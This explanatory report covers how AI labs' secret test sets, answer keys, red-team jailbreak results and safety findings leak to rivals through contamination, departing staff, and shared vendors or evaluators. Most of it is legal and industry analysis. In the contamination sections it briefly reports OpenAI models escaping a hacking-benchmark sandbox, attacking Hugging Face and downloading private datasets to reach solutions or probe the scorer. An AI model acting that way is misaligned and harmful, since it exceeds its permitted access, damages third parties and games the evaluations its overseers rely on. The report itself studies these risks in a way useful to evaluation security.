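# Protecting secret AI test data and unpublished safety findings from leaks between competing labs

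## What labs keep secret about their tests, and what a leak costs

AI companies measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. They cite the scores in launch announcements and sales pitches, and also use them to decide whether a model is safe to release. Because a score means little if the model was trained on the questions, developers and outside testers keep much of their test material secret. They also withhold much of what they find, such as the prompts that broke a model's safeguards. Competing developers have the most obvious use for this information.

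A held-out set is a set of test questions that testers keep from a model's developer so that the score reflects ability rather than memory. The answer key contains the solutions or scoring rules, and testers often guard it more closely than the questions. An evaluator is an outside body that tests models, often for several competing labs. For example, the exercise behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research non-profit, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An insider is an employee or contractor with authorised access at a lab or an evaluator.

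A leak occurs when confidential material reaches someone not entitled to it, whether by theft, carelessness or inference. Machine-learning papers use "leakage" more loosely, for anything in a test that lets a model use information it should not have. Contamination, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) treats as one form of leakage, means test material reaching a model's training or tuning, by accident or on purpose. Contamination and leaks often occur separately. For example, questions from a public website can contaminate a model although nobody leaked them, and a rival's manager can read a stolen answer key that is never used in training.

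### What a rival gains

In GDPVal, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, domain experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this approach as expensive but increasingly necessary. A rival that obtained such tasks could train on them, or on close imitations, and score higher without having a better model.

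The answer key is more valuable than the questions, since it lets a rival train directly towards whatever earns marks. Under the terms in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI sees the solutions to most of the mathematics problems it commissioned, but only the questions for a set of 50. In coding tests the key is usually a set of hidden checks, which can include requirements that the task never states. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and specifies no vocal ranges, although the hidden checks test for them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, gave all four ranges when researchers asked it to list its instructions. Choir ranges are textbook knowledge, so that example is weak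 evidence by itself. But the same probe turned up apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, against 6 of 66 for the older Kimi K3, which is stronger evidence of a leak.

Test logs and transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, reveal something about a developer's plans to its competitors. In a post on confidentiality, METR (2026) describes limiting three facts about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved: what it can do, when the testing happens, and which developer made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename even in private conversation. These precautions are reasonable because such information is easy to leak. METR's examples include a calendar entry visible on a meeting-room display, a bet on a public prediction market, and an admission that METR does *not* have access to some model, which helps others work out which models it does have. A competitor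 who learned that a model had gone out for testing could guess at its launch date.

Transcripts can leak too. In May 2026 METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer, and a bug in the tool made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was supposed to hold only output from public models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same tool in passing, but METR (2026) found no sign that they discovered the bug. It believed they wanted money, and possibly access to frontier models, which makes this a near miss rather than a case of one lab spying on another.

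Red-team results are records of attempts to make a model misbehave, including the prompts that worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biology safety questions without triggering moderation. A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. By July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) had raised the reward to $50,000 and turned the scheme into a continuing private programme. Anyone who obtained a winning prompt before OpenAI fixed the weakness would have a working attack on its product. A competitor might show the attack to a customer, or test whether its own model had the same flaw.

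The last category is unpublished safety findings, which are results about a model's dangerous abilities, flaws or misbehaviour. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly searchable data store. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. The draft also disclosed a new, larger and more expensive tier of models, and a plan to give cyber defenders early access. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public by default, so close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible without a break-in. A rival reading the draft would have learned both a safety assessment and a release strategy.

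A safety finding can also help a lab's competitors win business. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), a classified National Security Agency review concluded that xAI's Grok had security problems that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. People familiar with the review said it discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The finding came from government reviewers, but any of the other three firms could have used such a finding to sell against xAI.

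### Drift, contract and taking

Public test data gets into training data without anyone breaking a rule. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems drawn from open-source Python projects that many AI developers also train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken, a result of bad test design that secrecy would not have prevented.

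OpenAI's contractual access to the FrontierMath solutions is not a leak, because the company paid for the problems and owns them. The complaint was about disclosure, since many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was the sponsor. Readers of OpenAI's FrontierMath scores would still want to know which solutions the company could see.

People or AI models can also take material without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on a hacking benchmark broke out of their isolated test environment, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded private datasets. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the two public accounts. OpenAI first said the models were looking for the test's solutions, while an independent investigation found that they were mainly trying to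 understand the scorer.

The remedy depends on how the information leaked. Trade-secret law, for instance, protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so it doesn't help against drift. But the three kinds of leak often look identical from outside. Kimi K3.1 Pro's recall of hidden rules is evidence that test content reached the model, but it doesn't show how.

### What exposure does to a score

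Suppose a model truly solves 40% of a benchmark's items. It has seen 30% of the items in training, and it solves 95% of those. Assuming that the seen items are no easier than the rest, its score is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 95% = 28% + 28.5% = 56.5%.

If 30% of a test's questions leak, and a model solves 95% of the leaked questions but only 40% of the rest, the leak inflates its score by 16.5 points, from 40% to 56.5%. The inflation is the leaked share times the gap between the two success rates (0.3 × (95 − 40)). The model would rank above a competitor that solves 50% without having seen any of the questions.

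Anyone who knew which items the model had seen could drop them, score the remaining 70%, and recover the true 40%. Usually nobody outside the lab knows, and the lab may not either. The same 56.5% then fits very different models, even if everyone agrees on the 95%:

| Share of items seen | True ability behind a score of 56.5% |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 56.5% |
| 10% | 52.2% |
| 20% | 46.9% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
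| 40% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 18.0% |

A lab that scored 56.5% without seeing the questions in advance cannot show from the score alone that it belongs in the top row. Customers can no longer use the scores to compare labs, and the honest lab doesn't get credit for its result. Even the lab with the inflated score can no longer tell whether its latest training method helped.

The 95% figure applies to items that a model has memorised word for word, and weaker exposure has a smaller effect. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 families of new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a private fact that determined the right one. Singh trained two copies of the same model, each on the private facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task had one exposed copy and one unexposed copy to compare. Across two models and two kinds of task, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to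 10.7 points from a baseline of about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the effect, so a lab cannot clean a leaked test by paraphrasing it. Changing the tasks' underlying structure still left 2.8 to 5.6 points of the effect.

Real models show how hard the correction is. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models (models before their tuning into assistants) keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited other questions from the same tests, with answers, including 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The paper recomputes each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first place among the four to last.

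That penalty is harsh because it denies credit for items the model could have solved anyway. In the worked example, it would give 28%, well below the true 40%. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the recited items and about 86% of the others. Memorization may have added only about five points there, or the matching rule, which accepts only complete reproductions, may have missed other items that ERNIE had also seen. The data fit both explanations, which imply very different effects from memorization.

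### Five kinds of contamination

Keeping test questions secret prevents only some of the problems that make scores wrong. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five kinds, according to the defence each one defeats, and argue that a private held-out set stops only one of them.

| Kind | What reaches the model | What closes the route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The test item itself, even reworded or translated | Holding the test out; removing its items from training data |
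| Derivative | The document from which the item's author worked | Tracking sources; questions that need several sources at once |
| Temporal | The outcome that the model is supposed to predict | Questions still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The general pattern of such questions | Altered or freshly generated variants |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolating the test; reading transcripts; watching the boundary |

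A medical benchmark that nobody outside the evaluator has ever seen can still be contaminated if its questions were written from published case reports. Those reports are on the web, so they are probably in the training data. If they are, the benchmark has derivative contamination from the day it is created, even though no leak has occurred, and no security measure could have prevented it.

Acquired contamination extends the usual definition, because no test data enters training. An agent may find the answer in the test environment, for example in a code project's version history, or on the web. It may also get past the test's isolation, as the July incident showed is possible. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates three degrees of contamination in agents that search the web: a search result that reveals the benchmark's name, a page with the question, and a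 page with both question and answer. A benchmark's makers cannot certify in advance that none of this will happen, because it depends on what a particular model does in a particular run.

Published reports seldom let readers check for contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine one evaluation in each of 38 documents, and none of the documents addressed all five kinds of contamination. Twelve of the documents were system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside a new model, and none of these mentioned a control against direct contamination for the evaluation examined. The coders often disagreed about whether acquired contamination applied, so that category needs clearer rules before anyone relies on its statistics.

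### Why safety findings are different

A leaked test question spoils a measurement, which is a setback, but the evaluator can write new questions and nobody outside the industry is directly harmed. A leaked attack is more dangerous because anyone who obtains it can use it against the model. If a prompt from OpenAI's biology bounty got out, the people with the strongest reason to want it might not be competitors. Retiring the test would not stop them, so the developer would have to fix the model or its safeguards.

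A leaked warning may do good. After the press reported the government's internal findings on Grok, the US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon had dealt with them before reportedly allowing the model into classified systems. She also asked for summaries of the agencies' concerns and for any testing the department had done. Without the leak she would have had little to ask about. But the press accounts were second-hand and largely anonymous, and readers could not check the test methods behind them. xAI could fairly have made the same objections, although it did not respond to the Journal's request for comment.

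Who receives a finding matters as much as what it contains. If a warning about a model reaches the public, customers can act on it and the developer comes under pressure to fix the fault. If it reaches only one competitor, who uses it only in sales meetings, customers outside those meetings keep using the flawed model.

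## How secrets leave with departing staff

The people who write a lab's private tests and attack its models can change jobs, and a competing lab is an obvious next employer. To train on a held-out test set, a rival needs hundreds of problems with their answers, which hardly anyone could remember, so somebody has to copy a file. But a safety finding may be only one sentence long. An employee who knows which attack gets past a model's safeguards, or which dangerous-capability test the model failed, can take that knowledge to a new job without copying anything.

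A held-out test set could fit in one email. Five hundred problems with worked solutions, at 2,000 words each, come to a million words, or about 6 megabytes of plain text. A partial copy would also do damage. Someone who took 150 of the problems would expose 30% of the test, the share that raised a score from 40% to 56.5% in the earlier worked example.

The best-documented account of how staff take secrets with them comes from a lawsuit over consumer hardware. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, two OpenAI employees who had come from Apple, and io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had bought. In its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), Apple accuses them of stealing designs, manufacturing methods and supplier information. OpenAI denies this and has since accused Apple of the same thing. No court has ruled on whether anyone took or used a secret.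 The allegations concern hardware, but staff could take AI test questions or red-team results by the same routes. Apple could describe those routes in unusual detail because it read messages that staff had left on company laptops.

### Copied files and unreturned laptops

Apple says that departing employees emailed confidential material, including engineering data and some AI-related documents, to their personal accounts around the time they left. One of the two individual defendants is Tang Tan, who led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. In July, Apple alleged that Tan had emailed himself information about suppliers before leaving. By December, according to Engadget's *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*, Apple was also alleging that he had moved tens of thousands of files and a work email account from a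 company MacBook to a personal computer, and had obscured confidentiality markings on documents.

A departing employee would most naturally take a held-out test set and its answer key by copying a folder. If the employee ran safety testing, a copy of their mailbox might contain drafts of unpublished findings, arguments over which results to trust, and arrangements with outside evaluators. AI labs have accused each other's recruits of taking secrets. For example, NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Engineer For Allegedly Taking Secrets To OpenAI* describes xAI's claim that an engineer who had helped train Grok took company secrets shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI.

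A departing employee who keeps a work laptop has its files without copying them, so a security team watching for large transfers would see nothing. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left for OpenAI on 22 January 2026, kept at least one work computer and mentioned it to a former colleague within hours of leaving. Mint's *Apple expands allegations against OpenAI* reports that after Apple sued, several other former employees got in touch to return devices they had kept. They may have been hiding the devices or may have forgotten about them. For a lab, the worrying case would be a red-teamer's laptop, which might hold saved transcripts, attack scripts, and logins that still worked.

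### Accounts that stay open

More than two weeks after leaving, Liu allegedly found that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. Apple says he downloaded dozens of files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI, including one compilation of more than a thousand pages. Another file was a presentation on making and testing circuit boards, which covered the testing steps, how to interpret the data, and which faults each piece of equipment could diagnose. Of the material described in the complaint, this presentation is the closest to evaluation material. The equivalent at an AI lab would be an internal guide to running a dangerous-capability test and interpreting the results, which a rival could use to build a similar test or to prepare a model for the original test.

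Apple says the bug was rare and quickly fixed. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) replies that leftover access is common at Apple and that the company fails to manage accounts when people leave. Reporting by The Information, summarised in MacTech's *Oops! Apple apparently made it really easy for former employees to access* (2026), gives this claim some outside support. More than half a dozen former Apple employees said they could still open shared work documents, and some received notifications when colleagues updated the files. They had made no effort to keep access, and the reporting traced the problem to Apple's practice of encouraging staff to link personal Apple IDs to company-funded iCloud storage.

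Apple says it does not pursue former employees who accidentally keep files on personal iCloud accounts, according to WSVN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight*. Such accidents explain how honest people end up holding confidential files, but not the alleged downloads from network storage, which is a separate system.

An account left open after someone leaves can do more lasting harm than a copied file, because it also gives access to new material. A former tester who could still read a shared folder would see results for models built after they left and new versions of the held-out test set, including any written to replace a leaked one.

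### Former colleagues and job interviews

Apple also alleges that a former colleague still at the company, whom Liu was recruiting to OpenAI, gave him frequent updates for months on active projects, vendor decisions and engineering details. He allegedly used her work computer, coached her on copying files without alerting the security team, and told her to move their conversation to a private messaging app. She joined OpenAI in April.

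OpenAI published messages in which Apple employees ask Liu for help with their own work in January, February and March, after he had left. In March, one participant called the discussion "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. The messages are good evidence that Apple's staff started some of the contact, but they are a weaker defence of the contact itself, since they show an OpenAI employee and Apple employees discussing Apple's prototype schedule. They also don't cover the alleged downloads.

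A friend inside a lab is a good source of short, current facts. One message could reveal that a new model has failed its biology tests or that an evaluator has just received the model. A friend would struggle to pass on a whole test without sending files.

Candidates can reveal similar information in job interviews. Apple says Tan used an internal project codename to ask a candidate about the plan for an unannounced product. OpenAI allegedly asked candidates for slides on their recent work and told them to bring prototypes and "actual parts" for show-and-tell. One candidate was surprised that anyone could take parts out of the office. Apple added in a later filing, reported by Mint, that another employee had taken screenshots of confidential documents before an interview.

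According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers say that Tan followed industry-wide recruiting standards. The company also says Tan has always told staff not to use other firms' confidential information. Some of the disputed conduct is hard to classify because engineers show their skills by describing past work. When a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in June, she reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. A request to bring unreleased parts is harder to defend, if Apple can prove it.

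The same difficulty would arise in hiring a red-teamer. An interviewer could fairly test skill by asking "What is the best attack you have found?", but an honest answer could reveal an unfixed weakness in a competitor's model. An hour's interview could also reveal a testing method or a few sample tasks, though not several hundred problems. Codenames would give little protection. The animal names METR uses for unreleased models may confuse an eavesdropper, but an interviewer who used to work on the project can use the name to ask a precise question.

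### What people remember

Apple's list of trade secrets includes "negative know-how", meaning knowledge of which approaches its engineers have tested and rejected. Safety research produces a lot of this. A researcher may remember that a certain kind of training failed to stop a model from deceiving its users, or that a monitor never caught a certain trick. A rival that hired that person could skip the failed experiments and learn where the former employer's model is weak, without receiving any files.

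Few people could memorise 500 mathematical solutions, but some scoring rules are short enough to remember, such as the vocal ranges in the Terminal-Bench chorale task. A former test designer who remembered thirty such rules could help a rival write practice tasks that reward the same behaviour. These memories probably lose value as developers fix weaknesses and replace tests, but general lessons, such as which style of attack tends to work, should last longer.

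Departing employees still know what they learned at work after they return their laptops. Apple requires staff to sign intellectual property agreements that restrict what they may disclose or use after they leave. OpenAI challenged those agreements in counterclaims on 27 November. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI argues the agreements cover essentially everything non-public that an employee learns, even if it is not a trade secret, and so restrict people's use of their own professional skills. If OpenAI's reading is right, an engineer could breach the agreement just by avoiding a mistake that Apple had already made.

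Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says in Stanford Law School's *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is not illegal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if those employees took confidential documents and the company was using them. Taking documents is also much easier to prove than remembering an attack, because a download leaves a record on a server.

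### How the dispute has developed

Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February about its concerns and never got a reply. But emails that OpenAI published show that Apple's outside lawyer sent OpenAI's general counsel a letter, then a second message, meant for a former Apple employee, thanking him for a phone call the two had never had. The general counsel complained to Apple's own lawyers the same evening, and OpenAI says it heard nothing more for five months. The subject line did refer to former Apple employees keeping confidential information, so OpenAI knew the general concern, but it says Apple never raised the specific allegations. If secrets were moving between the companies, the mix-up allowed this to continue for another five months.

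On 3 August Apple widened its case, claiming that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). Mint puts the number at 10 or more, not counting Liu, Tan and the colleague Liu recruited. Only one reported claim comes close to AI development. Apple alleged that a former engineer had used its circuit drawings to train AI models at OpenAI (iPhone in Canada, 2026, *OpenAI Hits Back at Apple, Slams Company’s “Sloppy” Exit Policies*).

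OpenAI's main legal reply, made in its motion to dismiss, is that Apple never properly identified the information that counts as a protectable trade secret (MacRumors, *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2026). The argument has some merit, because the July complaint mostly lists broad categories, such as battery systems and metal-finishing techniques, although it also describes a few individual files. Apple now claims at least 481 secrets in its proposed new complaint. A lab whose held-out test set had leaked could answer this objection more easily, because it could give the judge the exact questions, but a lab that had lost a red-teamer's know-how would face the same objection as Apple.

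In October the judge, Edward Davila, said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop using its information, but the newspaper describes a voluntary concession that the judge can enforce. Neither the judge's remark nor the agreement establishes that anyone took Apple's information.

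Hours before that hearing, OpenAI accused a worker who had come from Apple, and returned there after six months at OpenAI, of sending over a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) lists images of an unreleased device, engineering data and supplier information among them. Some of the files were sent just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, the worker's last day. OpenAI says it discovered the transfers only through a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit. It also says the worker presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives, including, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*, the vice president of operations in Asia.

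Apple replied that, as of 12 October, it had been unable to find any confidential OpenAI information, and that OpenAI had filed without notice. Both companies could be telling the truth. A search of Apple's own systems would not find files in someone's personal accounts, and executives can remember a presentation without keeping the slides. An AI lab would face the same problem if it hired a rival's tester and then had to show that the tester had brought none of the rival's red-team results.

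JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* mentions two earlier disputes over departing engineers, Apple against the chip start-up Rivos and Waymo against Uber, and both ended in settlements. If this case also settles, the public may never learn whether Apple or OpenAI is right.

### How many people move

Apple says in its complaint that OpenAI employs more than 400 former Apple employees, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure or whether the figure includes people who worked elsewhere between the two companies. The figure is a count at one moment, not a yearly rate of departures.

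Liu, Tan, the recruited colleague and the 11 others make 14 people whom Apple suspects, or about 3.5% of 400. According to MacTech, Apple has also sent letters to about 40 former employees, asking them to preserve documents but not accusing them of anything. The 3.5% could be too low, because Apple's evidence comes from its own devices and systems, and it says it can see almost nothing of what happens inside OpenAI. It could also be too high, since some of the 14 may have kept files by accident or done nothing wrong.

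These numbers cover people leaving a hardware company for an AI developer, not people moving between frontier AI labs, and few of them would have seen a held-out test. For test data, the relevant group is the much smaller number of staff who could open the questions, answer keys or red-team records before moving to a direct competitor. Even an exact count of that group would show only how many people had the opportunity to leak, not how many did. Most people who change jobs do nothing wrong, and Apple's own lawyer told the judge that OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400.

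## How secrets leak through shared suppliers and outside testers

Several competing labs can give their secrets to the same supplier. Two kinds of firm receive these secrets: data vendors, which hire people to write and grade the examples that labs use to train and test their models, and evaluators, which test the models themselves.

Mercor, a data vendor in San Francisco, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A lab has to explain to such a vendor what it wants, so it sends prompts and a rubric, which is the list of points on which a grader marks an answer. It may also let the vendor's workers use a prototype model so that they can rate its replies. A training rubric can closely resemble the answer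 key to a held-out test if the lab trains and tests the same skill. The vendor could also guess from a sudden order for thousands of tax-law problems that the lab's next model was weak at tax law.

Labs share vendors partly because experts are scarce. A firm that has already found interventional radiologists willing to write hard questions can serve a second lab far more cheaply than that lab could recruit its own. Labs also share evaluators because comparing models from different labs requires one body to run the same tests on all of them. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models of the four labs it covered, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that METR also had non-public information, such as how the companies use those models internally. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents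 at three of those labs involved a single testing firm, Irregular.

### When a rival buys into the supplier

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data vendors. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to Meta to work on "superintelligence", and some of his staff were due to follow. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which all compete with Meta, were reportedly Scale customers.

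Google had the most to lose. Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that Google spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and planned to spend $200 million on human-annotated data in 2025. Single annotations cost up to $100, so $200 million would buy at least two million. Anyone who could read that many would have a detailed picture of what Google wanted Gemini to learn. Reuters' anonymous sources said that Google planned to leave Scale and had already talked to its competitors about taking over the work. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly considering leaving too. Google declined to comment.

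OpenAI gave a different reason for leaving. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first told a conference in Paris that it would stay: "We don't want to ice the ecosystem, because acquisitions are going to happen." Days later, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work. The spokesperson said that this had begun before Meta's investment, that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. Forbes had also reported that OpenAI had been reducing its Scale work for months, which supports this account. OpenAI's departure is therefore poor evidence that labs leave a supplier once a rival owns part of it. Google's is better evidence,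 because Google was still planning to spend more.

Scale said it would remain an independent business, with deeper commercial ties to Meta. Meta's 49% stake does not by itself entitle it to read other customers' files, but Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and directors normally learn which customers are growing and what they are buying. Scale could set up an information barrier, a rule and a technical block that keep one project's secrets from colleagues on another. That could stop Meta's staff from opening Google's folders, but Wang would still remember what he learned while running the company. Customers also had no easy way to check whether a barrier was working. None of these reports describes Scale passing a client's material to Meta, but Google reportedly decided to leave.

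A lab can also hire a supplier's staff without acquiring the company. In June 2026 Meta recruited the co-founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that sells automated red-teaming and had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and a US government standards agency. Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*, citing Semafor, reports that Meta let the team go after four months and blamed "clashing work styles". Nobody has reported a leak, but the team has now worked for three competing developers and may remember weaknesses in its clients' models.

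### When hackers breach the supplier

The attack that reached Mercor in March 2026 began when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Through Trivy, the group obtained the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. It then published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware, which collected passwords, cloud credentials and database logins from machines that installed either version. The two versions were online for roughly 40 minutes, according to The Next Web. TechInformed, citing the security firm Datadog, dates the LiteLLM compromise to 24 March, while The Next Web gives 27 March.

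Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM supply chain attack and said it had moved promptly to contain the incident. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed on its leak site to have Mercor's data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports a claim of up to four terabytes, while *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Smalley) reports that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor's spokesperson would not say at the time whether the gang's claim was connected to the LiteLLM attack, or whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data.

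The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to contain Slack messages, internal tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The evidence that the stolen data included evaluation material is weaker. In a personal blog post based on press and security-research reports, ajing (2026) lists evaluation rubrics and preference annotations (records of which answer a person preferred) among the stolen data, and says Mercor's workers had produced them for six companies, including Apple and Amazon. This account is second-hand, and the claim of theft originally came from Lapsus$.

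The size of the theft doesn't show whether held-out test data was taken. According to The Next Web's summary of court filings and the hackers' own claims, the stolen data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Those items account for nearly all of the four terabytes. But 500 test problems with worked solutions take up only about 6 megabytes, by the earlier estimate, so a whole held-out set could be too small to change the rounded total.

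Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not paused its projects, and by early April Anthropic had made no public comment on its own exposure. Labs were reportedly worried about exposing how they select data, instruct annotators, and plan training, which a competitor would find harder to copy than a dataset.

Lapsus$ allegedly offered the Mercor data for $1 million on a non-exclusive basis, so it could sell the same files to several buyers. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, compares this with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day. If the files covered a substantial share of Mercor's projects, a buyer would get them for a tiny fraction of what they cost to make. Kannegieter expects developers trying to catch up with the leading labs, especially in China, to want such data. But he offers no evidence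 that any of them bought it and concedes that outsiders did not know how much annotated data had leaked.

There is one report of the stolen material helping someone reach a lab's secrets. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's April report that members of a private Discord chat had gained access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased model, on the day Anthropic announced it. One member was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. If Bloomberg's account is right, the Mercor data included information about at least one lab's internal systems and became dangerous when combined with a contractor's legitimate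 access. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks and isn't known to have had any link to a competing lab, though a competitor could have used the same method.

On 25 June, Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation with Google's security firm Mandiant and others. It said the breach affected sensitive information of a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud. Plaintiffs in a class action had put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000, which would be under 1% of five million, so the two descriptions may agree. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports a company notice that sensitive personal data of clients and customers was also compromised. A lab cannot learn from a notice about personal data whether a competitor now has its rubrics or project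 plans.

The breach seems to have done little lasting damage to Mercor's business. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company had lost Meta as a customer but still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as clients, and was in talks to raise money at twice its October valuation. The remaining labs may have learned privately that their material was safe, or may have had no better supplier to switch to.

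#### Does using more vendors help?

Friar said that OpenAI buys data from many vendors. Spreading the work limits what each vendor knows, but it also gives hackers more places to look. Suppose that each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. A lab with one vendor has a 5% chance of exposure. If it uses four, and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses some of its material is

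1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

A lab that splits its secrets among four vendors is more likely to suffer a breach than a lab that uses one, but each breach would expose perhaps a quarter as much, so the expected loss is about the same. For a held-out test, the lab is better off keeping all the questions with one well-defended vendor, because even a partial leak distorts the score. The case for splitting is stronger for training plans, since no single vendor would see the whole plan.

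Breaches at different vendors are not really independent, however. As the LiteLLM attack showed, four vendors that install the same library could all lose their credentials in the same hour, so a lab that wants to spread its risk has to consider what software its vendors use as well as how many it has.

### When suppliers compete for the same customer

Six months before the breach, on 3 September 2025, the rival vendor Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, in federal court in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Scale accuses Ling in the complaint of downloading more than 100 customer-strategy and other proprietary documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. He allegedly met Mercor's chief executive while still employed at Scale.

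Scale also alleges that, before leaving the company, Ling pitched Mercor's services to one of Scale's largest clients, which the complaint calls "Customer A". Claims Journal (2025) reports that a significant portion of the documents concerned this customer and that, according to the complaint, Mercor still had Ling working on the customer's account. The customer's name is not public. The article also says that OpenAI had turned to Mercor for specialised data, but this does not establish that OpenAI is Customer A.

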